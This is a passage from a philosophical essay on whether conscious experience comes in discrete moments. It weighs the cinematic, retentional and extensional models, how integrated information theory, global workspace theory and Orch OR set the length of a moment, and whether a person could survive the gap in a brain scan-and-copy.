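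Each principle is plausible alone, but they conflict if we really hear D follow C. If we are aware of the whole succession at one moment, our awareness of it doesn't take half a second. Supporters of the retentional model therefore give up concurrence, and supporters of the extensional model give up simultaneous awareness. Supporters of the cinematic model can keep both, because they deny that we ever, strictly speaking, hear one note follow another.

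### Snapshots

On the cinematic model, a moment of experience is like a single still from a film. While a pianist plays E, the listener's experience contains only E. The moment can last a short time, like a camera's exposure, because sounds and colours take time to register. But Hoerl specifies that it must contain no information about the order of events. Neighbouring moments are connected only because they happen one after another in the same person, who remembers the earlier ones.

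Thomas Reid defended this view in 1785. He argued that the senses work only in the present, and that one thing cannot follow another within a single point of time, so we need memory to notice movement. On this account, the listener hears E and remembers C and D.

The clock is a problem for Reid because, on his account, we see where any hand is now and remember where it was, so the faster and slower hands should seem alike. Gilbert Plumer, who defended the cinematic model in 1985, accepted this and suggested that people who can't see the slower hands moving haven't looked for long enough. Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, also objected that when we remember a scale, we remember notes following one another, so memory seems to require an earlier experience of succession and can't be what produces it. Hoerl notes that Husserl would have to show that his own theory escapes the same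 difficulty.

Another version of the model, which Hoerl finds in John Locke, does not rely on memory. The listener's experiences come in the same order as the notes, and this resemblance is supposed to explain why the listener is aware of the order. But the resemblance can help only if the listener is aware that the experiences follow one another, which is the kind of awareness the model was meant to explain.

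### Moments that contain the recent past

On Husserl's retentional model, the recent past stays in experience in a form called retention. While the note E sounds, the listener's experience contains E as present, D as just past and C as a little further past, along with some expectation of what comes next. A moment later, E is just past and D has moved further back. Each moment is connected to the one before it because it contains a modified version of that moment's contents.

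On this model, an experience of three notes can be much shorter than the notes. Michael Tye, a philosopher who defends the general idea, points out that we can represent events in a different order from the one they happened in. His example is the sentence "The green flash is after the red flash", which mentions the green flash first though it happened second.

The main difficulty is explaining how something experienced now could seem to be past. A retained note can't just be a fainter one, because a listener can hear a loud sound and a soft one at the same time without the soft one seeming earlier. Husserl insisted that retention was neither ordinary memory nor a mental image, but Dainton complains that this doesn't explain how it works. Arstila reviews four accounts of how the contents of a single moment could seem to come one after another and finds them all inadequate, though a better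 account is still possible.

### Moments that take time

The psychologist William Stern argued in 1897 that the principle of simultaneous awareness was a dogma. On the extensional model, which develops Stern's idea, an experience of succession is itself spread out in time. If hearing C followed by D takes half a second, the hearing of C fills the first quarter-second and the hearing of D fills the next. The two are parts of one experience, although they never exist at the same time.

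Such an experience can last only as long as the experienced present. If that is half a second, the listener can hear only two of the notes together. The listener then has two extended experiences, C followed by D and D followed by E. In 1915 Bertrand Russell proposed that neighbouring experiences of this kind overlap. On this view, the hearing of D that ends the first is the same event as the hearing of D that begins the second, so the listener hears D only once.

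C. D. Broad's 1923 theory shows why the shared part matters. Broad thought that a person has a continuous series of momentary acts of awareness, each of which takes in a short stretch of time. A brief flash would fall within many of these acts, so it seems the person should experience it many times, but nobody does.

Russell also saw that being experienced together is not transitive. The listener hears C with D and D with E, but not C with E. If it were transitive, everything we had experienced since waking would be part of a single present.

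If only the present instant exists, the hearing of C no longer exists while the listener hears D, so it's hard to see how the two could be parts of one experience, as the extensional model claims. But the main difficulty is explaining what makes them one experience rather than two in a row.

### Co-consciousness and overlap

Dainton's answer is that the experiences are co-conscious, which means that the person has them together. Someone who watches a pianist's hands while listening has the sight and the sound together, and Dainton thinks the hearing of C can be connected to the hearing of D just as directly. He thinks this togetherness is a basic feature of experience that we can't analyse into anything simpler. On his view, a stream of consciousness can last for hours because each short stretch overlaps the next.

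Co-consciousness is symmetric, so it can't explain why C seems to lead into D and not D into C. Dainton therefore adds that every sound we hear has a built-in direction of flow. Arstila objects that this only describes what needed explaining. Simon Prosser, a philosopher who rejects the experienced present, can't tell what it would be like for experiences at different times to be co-conscious, unless short-term memory preserved the earlier one.

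If Dainton is right, it matters a great deal whether the moments overlap. Suppose they last half a second and come end to end, so that one contains C followed by D and the next contains E followed by F. The listener would hear C lead into D and E lead into F, but would never hear D lead into E. They would miss half the transitions in the scale, and shifting the scale by a quarter of a second would change which half, but nobody notices anything like this.

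Frames, in White's sense, don't overlap, because each gives way to the next. If only overlap connects neighbouring experiences directly, someone whose experience came in frames would have no phenomenal continuity from one frame to the next. Dainton also bases an account of personal survival on this kind of continuity. Having a smallest unit of experience wouldn't be enough to break that continuity. Dainton has argued that even the smallest parts of a stream have some duration, and a part of that size could belong to two neighbouring presents.

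Hoerl points out that snapshots could follow one another without gaps, and that an extended experience could contain brief periods without awareness. The models therefore don't correspond exactly to the two sides of the dispute about discreteness.

### Chuard's snapshots and Lee's atoms

Philippe Chuard, who defends the cinematic model today, accepts that we seem to experience change directly but denies that we do. *Experiential holism in time* (Chuard, 2022) divides the view into three claims: very short experiences occur one after another, a longer experience is just a series of them, and the properties and arrangement of the short ones completely determine what the longer one is like.

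Ian Phillips holds nearly the opposite view, that a stretch of experience lasting some hundreds of milliseconds is more basic than any instant within it. On this view, a batsman experiences the ball as moving at a given instant only because that instant belongs to a longer experience of the ball's flight. Chuard replies that the main reasons philosophers give for treating the whole as more basic than its parts are compatible with treating the parts as more basic. In an earlier paper, *Temporal Experiences and Their Parts*, Chuard argued that the extensional model gives no credible reason to think that an experience of C followed by D is anything more than hearing C and then hearing D.

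That is a fair challenge to Dainton, who can only answer that the difference is basic. But Chuard still has to explain why watching a clock's second hand seems like seeing movement. Snapshots of the second hand change noticeably from one second to the next and snapshots of the hour hand don't, but that only explains why the two experiences differ.

Geoffrey Lee (not the Lee who wrote *Consciousness & Continuity*) argues in *Temporal Experience and the Temporal Structure of Experience* that our experiences of time are atoms, with no internal structure that mirrors the events they present. They last a short time, because brain processes do, but they have no shorter experiences as parts. The experience of the note C followed by D doesn't contain an earlier hearing of C and a later hearing of D. Lee reasons that for us to know C came before D, the brain has to keep some trace of C until D arrives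 and then combine the two, so the information about their order belongs to a state that forms after both notes have registered.

The brain very probably does keep such traces, but it may handle time in other ways too. Gerardo Viera, in *The Fragmentary Model of Temporal Experience and the Mirroring Constraint*, rejects Lee's argument. Viera thinks each sense may track intervals of less than a second through the way its own neural activity unfolds, much as ripples on a lake show how long ago a stone fell in. An experience that arose from such a process could be spread out in time, as the process is. But Viera thinks this isn't true in every case. For example, when experimenters put a short delay between a button press and a flash, the two seem closer together than they are, and sometimes the flash seems to come first. Viera concludes that neither side has a theory that covers all experience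 of time.

Even if Lee is right, the argument supports the existence of moments that contain information about time, as percepts do in the two-stage model. It doesn't show that one moment ends before the next begins, so it isn't an argument for frames.

### Does experience seem continuous?

Some philosophers don't share James's impression of a stream. In a passage that appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Temporal Consciousness*, Galen Strawson calls the metaphor inept and writes that consciousness "is always shooting off, fuzzing, shorting out, spurting and stalling". His description seems to fit a wandering train of thought better than listening to a long violin note. The interruptions people notice must also be much longer than the gaps that might separate frames. Still, James and Strawson both introspected and gave opposite descriptions, which is a reason not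 to rely much on either.

Daniel Dennett also calls consciousness discontinuous, but thinks it seems continuous. He compares it to vision at the blind spot, the area of the retina with no light-sensitive cells. With one eye closed, we see a white wall as unbroken white, although the open eye sends no signal from that area. Dennett thinks the brain may just have no information that anything is missing, whereas many scientists think it generates an experience to cover the hole. Similarly, we don't notice the interruptions when our eyes jump from one place to another, and Dennett thinks the brain has no need to fill them in.

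### Why the steps might not show

Some people seem to have experienced the world in steps. In 1983 Zihl, von Cramon and Mai described a patient with akinetopsia, an inability to see movement, who said she saw a series of still images. She could tell that one thing had come after another, but she couldn't judge when to stop pouring tea into a cup. The images seem to have changed about once a second or more slowly, depending partly on how fast things were moving. White argues that if experience came in static frames, all of us should have a faster version of her condition.

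Chuard suggests that any gaps between our experiences are too short to notice. Films make this sound plausible, though the images in a film aren't experiences. A cinema shows 24 images a second but flashes each one two or three times, because 24 flashes a second would flicker. Three flashes per image make 72 a second, above the highest flicker threshold that Haarlem and colleagues found. The film looks smooth because the viewer's visual system can't follow the flashes, but there is no second viewer inside the head to blend conscious frames together.

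Hoerl adds that if a gap could be too short to notice, a longer one would have to be noticeable. Noticing it would require some awareness of how one experience follows another, and the cinematic model hasn't explained how a person could have that. Chuard could make the simpler point that a gap between experiences isn't itself an experience, so there is nothing to notice. That would explain why we don't find gaps, but not why things seem to move.

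White considers whether slow processing might smear information across several frames and so hide the boundaries between them. This would work only if frames were shorter than the smallest interval the relevant processes can resolve. But people stop seeing flicker when flashes are about 20 ms apart, and most proposed frames are several times longer than that. Over a 100 ms frame, a ball crossing our view at 10 degrees a second moves about twice the width of the full moon. Smearing could hide a jump of that size only by stretching the ball into a streak, and we don't usually see moving balls as streaks.

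VanRullen and colleagues proposed in 2014 that the brain fits a model of continuous change to separate packets of information, much as it may fill in the blind spot. If the brain produces extra experience between the separate moments, experience is continuous after all. If it only makes each moment seem part of a continuous change, the smoothness is part of what each moment contains.

That second possibility is the most promising. Robin Le Poidevin explains why rocks seem to move in the waterfall illusion by supposing that the brain detects motion with one mechanism and tracks where things are with another. If so, a single moment could contain the impression that a ball is moving. Prosser (2017), in *Rethinking the Specious Present*, calls this the dynamic snapshot theory and uses it to explain how we see continuous changes.

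Akinetopsia fits this theory well. The patient could still tell the order of events but no longer saw movement, as we would expect if the brain handles the two separately. On this account, other people's moments contain motion and hers did not, so they don't see a faster version of her world. But she is only one patient, and we have only her description. She might have had an unbroken experience of a scene that looked still until it changed, so her case doesn't show that experience comes in frames.

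A. McKenna objects that even the illusory motion of the rocks has to last for some time. That is true, but a series of frames that each contained an impression of motion would last for some time too. It is less clear whether the idea extends beyond sight. The step from C to D is abrupt, so the change in pitch has no speed, and Prosser gives a separate account of changes like this. Arstila thinks each kind of experienced change has a dedicated mechanism, and cites experiments in which people have a gut feeling that something in a picture has changed but can't see what. McKenna sees no evidence for a set of such mechanisms, and points out that people can go blind but never seem to lose all sense of time.

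Labels that give each event its place in time are harder to defend than labels for motion. Arstila points out that if a mechanism attached them, we would expect it to fail in some patients, to whom everything might seem past or events might appear in no coherent order. Arstila knows of no such cases.

### What the feeling of continuity is evidence for

Phillips argues that the way experience feels shows that it extends over time. We can judge the order of our own experiences only by the order in which events seem to happen, so when the note C seems to come before D, we also seem to hear C before we hear D. Phillips adds that experience can't be systematically misleading about itself, so we must really hear C first.

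Viera agrees that we infer the timing of our experiences from the events they present, but doubts that the inference is safe. Suppose Susan is tracking two events that she can't see. One device plays a tone for each event, in the right order. Another has two coloured lights, the first showing which event happened first and the second showing how much later the other came. Both devices give her the same information, so what she knows about the events doesn't show which device she used. In the same way, our experience of the note C followed by D might have successive parts, or it might be a single state that represents both notes. *Diachronic Unity and Temporal Transparency*, a reply to Phillips, raises the possibility that we have no introspective access to how long our experiences last.

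The feeling of continuity is therefore evidence about what our experiences contain, but much weaker evidence about how they are arranged in time. It is strong evidence against the idea that experience consists of moments with no trace of change or of the recent past. It doesn't rule out moments of a tenth of a second that do contain such traces, or gaps between those moments.

A copied person would have no better evidence. Suppose technicians stop a listener's brain just after D and start a copy a year later, exactly where the original left off, with E sounding. If the copy's first moment contains C and D as just past, E will seem to be the next note of a scale, and the copy will feel no interruption, whether Husserl's model or Dainton's is right. On Husserl's model, the copy's first moment would be connected to the original's last through its contents, as any moment is connected to the one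 before. On Dainton's, the copy's hearing of E would share nothing with the original listener's hearing of D.

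## How long is a conscious moment according to theories of consciousness?

Perception experiments rely on people's reports, which can't show whether experience itself comes in steps. A theory of consciousness offers another way to find out. If it identifies the physical process that makes up an experience, we can ask how long that process lasts, whether or not the person notices anything. The answer would also apply to an artificial brain, whose reports we might not trust.

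### The grain with the most causal power

Integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004, starts from features that every experience supposedly has, such as being unified and definite, and derives what a physical system must be like to have them. Its central quantity, φ (phi), measures how much more a system's present state constrains its own past and future than its parts would if they were disconnected. Two unconnected light switches have no φ because they have no connection to cut, while a group of neurons that all influence one another has some. According to IIT, a set of units is conscious if it has more φ than any set that overlaps it.

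The value of φ depends on the scale of the description. According to *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, from 2023, the units could be atoms, neurons or whole brain regions, and the time steps could be microseconds, seconds or minutes. In the theory, only the combination with the highest φ contributes to consciousness. Tononi's reason is that experience is definite and "flows at the speed it flows, neither faster nor slower".

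A conscious moment might fall at an intermediate timescale because a neuron's activity makes the most difference to the rest of the system somewhere between a microsecond and a minute. In one microsecond the neuron has barely begun to affect its neighbours, while over a minute its bursts and silences average out.

A coarser scale doesn't always have more φ, however. *Intrinsic cause-effect power* (2025) gives an example with two unreliable AND gates (an AND gate is a device that switches on only when both its inputs are on). Whether larger units had more φ than the gates depended on how reliable the gates were. *Intrinsic units* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2026) gives a general method for comparing scales.

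In principle, researchers could work out the grain of experience from the brain's causal organisation alone. But nobody has done this calculation for a brain, because the number of subsets to consider becomes impossibly large. Seven units have 127 subsets, and a hundred have more than 10³⁰. The figures that IIT's supporters give for the length of a moment therefore come from other sources.

*Exclusion and Underdetermined Qualia* (2019) questions the rule that only one scale counts. It argues that a person could have only one experience at a time even if each brain mechanism produced several pieces of integrated information. If so, the fact that experience is definite doesn't show that only one scale counts.

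### From snapshots to a structured present

Tononi and Koch (2015), in *Consciousness*, put the length of an experience at about 100 ms. They reasoned that successive experiences that depend on overlapping mechanisms should occupy separate windows of time, because otherwise the same mechanisms would be causing two things at once. The stream of consciousness would then be a series of snapshots, very close to frames, each of which could contain motion. In 2004, Tononi had left open whether experience comes in snapshots or flows, and had placed its time scale between 100 ms and 3 seconds.

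Comolatti, Grasso and Tononi (2024), in *Why does time feel the way it does?*, describe how one short state could contain a longer stretch of experienced time. Their model has seven units in a row, A to G, each standing for about 30 ms. The latest sound registers at G, and earlier sounds closer to A. If D and G are on and the rest are off, one tone is sounding now and another sounded about 90 ms ago. The whole row covers about 210 ms.

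A row of labelled tapes could preserve the order of sounds in the same way without feeling anything. Comolatti and colleagues therefore explain the feeling by the causal connections between the units. Each unit influences its neighbour on one side much more strongly than its neighbour on the other (connection strengths of 0.6 and 0.1), so a group such as C, D and E has its cause nearer the "now" end of the row and its effect nearer the "then" end. The researchers identify these directed groups with the moments that we feel slipping into the past. Short moments lie inside longer ones, and neighbouring moments overlap and join up. All these moments belong to a single state lasting about 30 ms, so an experience of 210 ms doesn't take 210 ms to have.

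Comolatti and colleagues assumed both figures. They chose 210 ms for convenience, and 30 ms because it is compatible with estimates from order and flicker thresholds. White found that these thresholds vary too much to support any single unit. So the 30 ms grain still comes from behaviour, although the theory was supposed to make that unnecessary.

*Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure* predicts that the length of the experienced present depends on the number of units in the row, and that the length of its shortest instant depends on the time each unit takes to update. At 30 ms a unit, a row of 100 would cover 3 seconds. Stimulating units near one end should make a sound seem to happen now, and stimulating units near the other should make it seem to have happened earlier. Changing the connections' strength should make time seem to speed up or slow down, even if brain activity stays at the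 same level. Testing these predictions would require finding such rows in the brain. Comolatti and colleagues suspect that they exist in areas that process sound, but acknowledge that little is known about where they are.

It is less clear whether IIT still predicts frames. In the 2024 account, each state reaches back about 30 ms from the present instant, and in principle a new state exists at every tick of physical time, perhaps a trillion times a second. Taken literally, that is a sliding window. But Comolatti and colleagues add that neurons change state much more slowly, so the experiences at many successive ticks would be identical or nearly identical. If they stay identical for a while and then change all at once, they form frames. If each differs slightly from the last, experience has a shortest instant but doesn't move in steps.

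### Does the newer account explain continuity?

Singhal, Mudumba and Srinivasan (2022, *In search of lost time*) objected to IIT's earlier account of experience as a series of separate snapshots. IIT's central claim is that an experience is identical to a causal structure, so every feature of the experience should have a counterpart in the structure. Experience seems continuous, and a series of separate snapshots has no counterpart to that continuity. Calling the continuity an illusion doesn't help, because IIT is meant to explain how things seem.

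They also argued that nothing in the theory connects one snapshot to the next. If a listener hears three beats separated by noise, the beats form a rhythm even though the snapshots containing them aren't next to each other. And a single time scale seems insufficient for music. When a melody repeats the same five notes in three bars, the third bar sounds different because of the first two. The listener is aware of notes that change over tens of milliseconds and of a pattern that lasts a second or two.

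Singhal and colleagues therefore proposed adding an axiom that experience always has duration, continuity and direction. Tononi had rejected such an axiom because some people report timeless experiences, for example in meditation. Singhal and colleagues replied that people also describe these states as having no parts and no specific content, which would count equally against IIT's existing axioms.

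The newer account addresses much of this. The sense of flow now has a counterpart in the causal structure, and its direction comes from the asymmetric connections. A single grain also no longer implies a single time scale, because one state can contain both short and long moments. Covering two seconds of melody would take either about 67 units of 30 ms each or units in higher brain areas that each cover a longer stretch.

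But the account explains the continuity within each experience, not the connection between one experience and the next. The earlier structures no longer exist, and they are linked to the present one because its contents include traces of theirs. As in Husserl's retentional model, this can explain why experience seems continuous. It doesn't meet Singhal and colleagues' further demand that the underlying process be continuous too, but the feeling of flow is weak support for that demand.

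### A late, widespread ignition

In global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988, the brain is like a large group of specialists that work separately and unconsciously. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared network, the workspace, that makes it available to the other specialists, including the systems for memory, planning and speech. Stanislas Dehaene and Jean-Pierre Changeux developed a version based on the brain's long-range connections. In their version, activity that passes a threshold reinforces itself and suddenly spreads across the brain, a process they call ignition.

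Dehaene and Changeux wrote in 2011 that activity in the first 200 to 300 ms after a stimulus contributes only to unconscious processing. They suggested that the stream of consciousness may be a series of "slow, global, and transiently stable cortical states". On this theory, a conscious moment would last as long as one such state does before another replaces it. The 300 ms figure is the time a content takes to enter the workspace. There is no formula for how long it stays there, which may depend on what else is competing to enter.

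It isn't clear that the states must be discrete. *The Temporally-Integrated Causality Landscape* (2021) contrasts IIT's series of separate instances with a workspace that can keep information active for seconds and update it continuously. This description also draws on work by Dehaene and Changeux. Sudden ignition is compatible with either view, since a state that begins abruptly can then change smoothly.

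Kent and Wittmann (2021) argue in *Time consciousness* that most theories of consciousness cover too little time. They cite a review of eight theories, four of which, including IIT and global workspace theory, dealt mainly with the first 100 to 300 ms after a stimulus. They say the experienced present lasts up to about three seconds. For example, listeners hear "Hey Jude" as one phrase, with "Jude" following "Hey". People can also tap along to a regular beat easily and accurately only if the beats are no more than about three seconds apart.

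Kent and Wittmann partly blame the experiments, because researchers usually study brief flashes and the responses that follow them. They recommend also studying people who are waiting for something to happen. They make an exception for the temporospatial theory of consciousness, which is based partly on slow, spontaneous brain activity with cycles lasting from one second to nearly three hours.

The complaint about global workspace theory is fair. Ignition might explain how each word becomes conscious, but not why the listener hears one word follow the other. The complaint is less convincing as an argument that a conscious state must last for seconds. Kent and Wittmann argue that our experience of time can't merely seem to extend in time unless time doesn't exist, but someone could believe that time is real and that a state lasting 30 ms can represent three seconds of it, much as Comolatti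 and colleagues do.

### A moment that ends when a quantum state collapses

Orchestrated objective reduction, or Orch OR, is a theory by the physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff. Unlike the other two theories, it includes a formula for how long a moment lasts. In quantum physics, an object can be in a superposition, a combination of two or more different states. We only ever observe one of them, and physicists disagree about when and how the others disappear. Penrose proposed that gravity makes a superposition unstable if its states place mass in different positions. The superposition then collapses into one state after an average time T:

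T ≈ ħ/E

Here ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. E is the gravitational self-energy of the difference between the two arrangements of mass, and a larger E brings collapse sooner. T is an average, like the half-life of a radioactive atom, so individual collapses would come at irregular intervals.

Hameroff and Penrose think the relevant superpositions occur in microtubules, tiny tubes of the protein tubulin inside cells. Each tubulin molecule could be in a superposition of two slightly different shapes, and each collapse across many tubulins would be a moment of consciousness.

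For a moment to last 500 ms, E must be about 2.1 × 10⁻³⁴ joules, less than a million-billionth of the energy of a photon of visible light. Hameroff and Penrose estimated that reaching this energy would take about a billion tubulins. If a neuron contains about 10 million tubulins and a tenth of them take part, that is about 1,000 neurons. A moment of 100 ms would take five times as many, or 5,000 neurons. If a tenth of the tubulins in all 86 billion neurons of the brain were in one superposition, it would last only about 6 billionths of a second.

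Hameroff and Penrose chose a moment of 500 ms and calculated how many tubulins it would need, so the formula doesn't predict that length. A different number of tubulins would give a different length, and the theory would predict the length only if someone could measure the number independently. Hameroff and Penrose have since suggested that slow moments might be beats between much faster collapses. For example, two processes that repeat 1,000 and 1,010 times a second go in and out of step ten times a second. This suggestion makes the theory easier to reconcile with any observed rhythm and therefore harder to test.

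*Conscious active inference II* links these collapses to the cycles in which the brain is thought to update what it perceives. In each cycle, expectations and sensory signals alter the state of the microtubules, partly through calcium flowing into active neurons. The collapse then selects one interpretation and influences which neurons fire. The paper's main argument is that perception changes abruptly, whereas activity in ordinary models of neurons changes continuously. Because a collapse is instantaneous, it would meet Fekete and colleagues' requirement that a discrete theory identify something in the brain that switches almost instantly.

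This argument is only as strong as the evidence that perception changes in this way. The paper treats masking as proof against a sliding window, but a sliding window with a short delay could also produce masking. Abrupt changes also don't require quantum physics, since a neuron fires suddenly when its voltage reaches a threshold. The paper accepts that a threshold could end each cycle but objects that it wouldn't explain why only some neurons' firing is conscious.

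The best-known objection to Orch OR is decoherence, the loss of a superposition through contact with its surroundings. Molecules constantly collide in the warm, wet brain, and in 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark estimated that a superposition in a microtubule would last about 10⁻¹³ seconds, trillions of times too short for the theory. Supporters reply that Tegmark treated the brain as if it were in thermal equilibrium, which no living cell is. They also cite room-temperature experiments in which microtubules showed superradiance, a quantum effect in which many molecules emit light together. The effect was stronger in larger structures.

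This makes it harder to dismiss every quantum effect in microtubules, but Orch OR requires far more. A billion tubulins would have to stay in a superposition of two shapes for half a second, and molecules emitting light together don't show that this is possible. Supporters also cite a study in which rats given a drug that binds to microtubules took about 69 seconds longer to lose consciousness under an anaesthetic. That suggests microtubules affect anaesthesia, but they could do so without any long-lived superposition.

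### Would a copy's own timing matter?

Suppose engineers build an artificial copy of a brain that does the same processing ten times faster. On global workspace theory, the speed itself shouldn't matter, because the copy would need to reproduce only the relations between ignition and the other processes, not the clock time of each ignition. Contents would take about 30 ms to enter the workspace instead of 300, but they would still compete and spread in the same way. The outside world would seem slow to the copy, and speech would be hard to follow unless someone sped it up.

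According to IIT, a copy's experience depends on how the copy is built. If every artificial neuron were a physical part with the same causal relations as the original but ran ten times faster, each 30 ms instant would take 3 ms. The experience should still feel the same, because IIT identifies it with the causal structure, not with the time that structure takes. But if the artificial parts were more reliable than neurons, φ might be highest at a different grain. The copy could then have different experiences while behaving in the same way.

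In 2024 Findlay, Marshall and others argued from IIT that an ordinary computer could simulate another system and reproduce everything it does without having the same experience, because the computer's own parts have a different causal structure. On this view, a program that represented time in steps of 30 ms wouldn't give the computer an experience with a grain of 30 ms.

Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, argue instead that if consciousness depends on computational organisation, a simulation is conscious when the machine running it really has that organisation, so that interfering with the machine's internal states has the same effects as interfering with the brain's. They question IIT's choice of hardware parts as the units, since combinations of parts might capture the machine's organisation better. They also allow for experience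 at more than one grain at once, so experience at the hardware's grain needn't rule out experience at the simulation's. They accept that they have no rule for deciding which grain matters. They add that if consciousness depends on temporal continuity or quantum effects, a copy would have to reproduce those as well.

The order in which a computer works could matter too. A single processor might update the simulated neurons one after another, so most of the time its memory contains a mixture of old and new states. *A Mind Cannot Be Smeared Across Time* (2026) formally distinguishes conditions that hold at the same time from conditions that each hold at some point within a window of time. If the parts of an experience must occur at the same time, a machine that produces them one by one won't have the experience, even if it gives all the right answers, but if they only need to occur within the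 same window, it might.

Under Orch OR, the physical material matters most. An ordinary digital copy could behave like the original, but it would have no conscious moments without the right quantum collapses. In a copy built from quantum devices, the length of a moment would depend on the gravitational self-energy of its superpositions. If that energy were a tenth of the brain's, a moment that lasted half a second in the brain would last five seconds in the copy, however fast the rest of its processing ran.

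## Could a person survive a gap between the last moment in the brain and the first in a copy?

A copy could be conscious and have experiences just like those of the original brain without being the same person. One reason to doubt that the person would survive is the transfer gap, since scan-and-copy could leave them with no experiences anywhere for years.

Someone who thinks experience comes in separate moments could reply with what we can call the argument from discreteness:

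1. Ordinary experience already consists of separate moments.
2. A person survives the passage from one moment to the next.
3. A transfer gap is only a longer passage of the same kind.
4. So a person can survive a transfer gap.

The conclusion follows if the three premises are true, but all three are open to doubt.

### Is a transfer gap like the passage between two moments?

Experiments on perception haven't shown that ordinary experience consists of separate moments. Even if it does, each percept might last until the next replaces it, like the readings on a digital watch. There would then be no gaps between moments, and a transfer gap wouldn't be a longer version of something that already happens in ordinary experience. The argument that it is requires stretches without experience between moments, as in the LIDA model. That is a stronger claim than discreteness, and experiments that rely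 on people's reports can't test it.

A better version of the argument doesn't depend on gaps. On Dainton's account, a stream of co-conscious experiences continues because each stretch overlaps the next. Frames don't overlap, so if experience comes in frames, an ordinary person's next frame is no more directly connected to the last one than a copy's first frame would be. Anyone who believes in frames and thinks we survive from one to the next therefore can't reject the copy just because its experiences don't overlap with the original's, and has to find something else that the copy lacks.

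Nearly everyone believes that we survive from one moment to the next, and Duncan (2019) tries to prove it in *A new argument for the phenomenal approach to personal persistence*. When you think "2 + 2 = 4", you can be certain that you are the one thinking it. The thought takes at least a few milliseconds, so you can also be certain that you lasted that long. The same goes for the next few milliseconds, and the next. If the same person is there at the start and end of each step, you last for as long as your experience continues without a break.

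This proof has a problem if experience comes in frames. If the whole thought fits into one frame, your certainty covers only that frame. If the thought takes several frames, your confidence that you began it has to come from what the latest frame contains. If technicians stopped a brain just after "2 + 2" and started a copy from there, the copy would notice no interruption, like the copied listener in the middle of a scale. It would seem to the copy that it had thought the whole sum. Duncan holds that seeming to think this thought is the same as thinking it, which implies that the copy began the thought and so is the original person. But on Duncan's own criterion of survival, someone with a new brain is not the same person. Duncan could reply that the proof covers only uninterrupted experience, but the copy would feel just as certain as someone who had never been interrupted. We probably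 do survive from one moment to the next, but this kind of certainty doesn't prove it.

A few philosophers would deny that we survive even the gaps between ordinary moments of experience. Galen Strawson argues that a self lasts only as long as an unbroken stretch of experience, and accepts that most people believe something very different. On his view, if experience came in ten separate moments a second with gaps between them, someone awake for 16 hours would be 576,000 successive selves. The argument from discreteness would then fail, but nobody would have a new reason to fear a transfer, because it would only end a self that was about to end anyway.

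The weakest premise is that a transfer gap is the same kind of gap as the one between two ordinary moments. Between ordinary moments the brain keeps working. On the two-stage model, unconscious processing is already building the next percept in the same neurons that built the last one. In scan-and-copy, that work stops and a different system takes it up. Wiley lists four breaks in this process: the copy is in a new place, consists of new matter, starts after a delay and starts from a standstill. A gap between two ordinary moments would involve none of these, only a pause in experience.

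| Event | Experience stops | Brain activity stops | A different brain takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between frames, if there are any | for milliseconds | no | no |
| Dreamless sleep | for up to a few hours | no | no |
| General anaesthesia | for hours | no, but it falls | no |
| Deep cooling during surgery | for hours | nearly or completely, for minutes | no |
| Scan-and-copy | for any length of time | completely | yes |

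The length of the gap is probably the least important of these differences. If people could survive a gap of 50 ms but not one of a year, there would have to be a limit somewhere in between, and nothing suggests where. If a recording of a brain doesn't change while it is in storage, a copy started after a century would be exactly like one started after a second.

Sleep also makes the premise about separate moments unnecessary, because people already know that they survive periods without consciousness. A night's sleep contains much longer gaps in consciousness than any theory puts between two moments. The harder questions are whether a person can survive a complete stop in brain activity and whether a person can continue in a different brain.

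### Does a person go where the stream goes?

One view is that survival consists in phenomenal continuity, the direct connection between neighbouring experiences in one stream. Dainton and Bayne (2005) defend this view in *Consciousness as a guide to personal persistence* against the more common view that survival consists in psychological continuity, meaning overlapping chains of memory, intention, belief and character.

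Gottlieb (2021), in *Persistence Without Personhood*, describes two imaginary machines from an argument by Dainton and Bayne. A stream diverter moves someone's flow of consciousness into another brain without their memory and character, and a brain-state scanner moves memory and character without the stream. Suppose someone uses both machines to swap you with a man called Smith. Your experience continues without a break in Smith's head, and your memories go with it. Dainton and Bayne conclude that you have moved. If someone uses only the scanner, your experience continues in your own head while Smith's memories replace yours, and they conclude that you have stayed where you were.

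Scan-and-copy is like using the scanner without the diverter. The copy gets the person's memories and character, but nothing carries the stream of consciousness across. Dainton makes a similar point in *The Phenomenal Self* (2008). According to Uzgalis's 2008 review of the same title, Dainton imagines using a map of every cell in a person's body to build exact replicas. The replicas would be conscious, and no psychological test could tell them from the original. Dainton concludes that phenomenal continuity explains survival better than psychological continuity does.

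Wiley has the opposite intuition about Dainton's cases. If one person keeps an unbroken stream of consciousness and another ends up with all the memories, Wiley thinks it is just as clear that the one with the memories is the original. Thought experiments alone won't settle this, because each side finds its own answer obvious.

Dementia is a more useful test because it really happens. People who expect to develop severe dementia usually care whether they will be in pain, even though they will have lost most of their memories and plans. This makes sense if a person continues for as long as their stream of consciousness does, or could. Wiley accepts the opposite consequence, that people whose memories have broken down through stroke or dementia are the strongest candidates for having lost their identity, even though they keep their brains. That view is consistent, but few of us would be indifferent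 to how a nursing home would treat us if we had dementia.

Gottlieb takes an intermediate view, on which phenomenal continuity may be enough to make someone the same subject of experience but doesn't by itself give anyone a reason to be concerned about that subject's future. Gottlieb's example is John, who dies and wakes in an afterlife where he still sees and hears but has no beliefs, desires or memories and can't think about what he experiences. John does seem to have little to look forward to, but the claim that he has no reason for concern is less convincing if the afterlife is painful.

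### The capacity for consciousness

If survival required an unbroken stream of experience, a different person would wake up after every dreamless sleep and every general anaesthetic. To avoid this conclusion, Johan Gustafsson has suggested that the last experience before sleep and the first one after it are co-conscious, as if the night hadn't happened. If so, a gap in time wouldn't by itself break a stream, and the same might be true of a much longer gap. But the only support for this is a few people's introspective reports, and people who have just woken up aren't reliable witnesses, since they may have forgotten a dream.

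The usual explanation of how people survive sleep is that they keep the capacity for consciousness. A sleeper isn't conscious but could be if an alarm went off. In *The Phenomenal Self*, Dainton identifies the self with a set of such capacities, which belong to the same self if they could contribute to one unified stream of consciousness.

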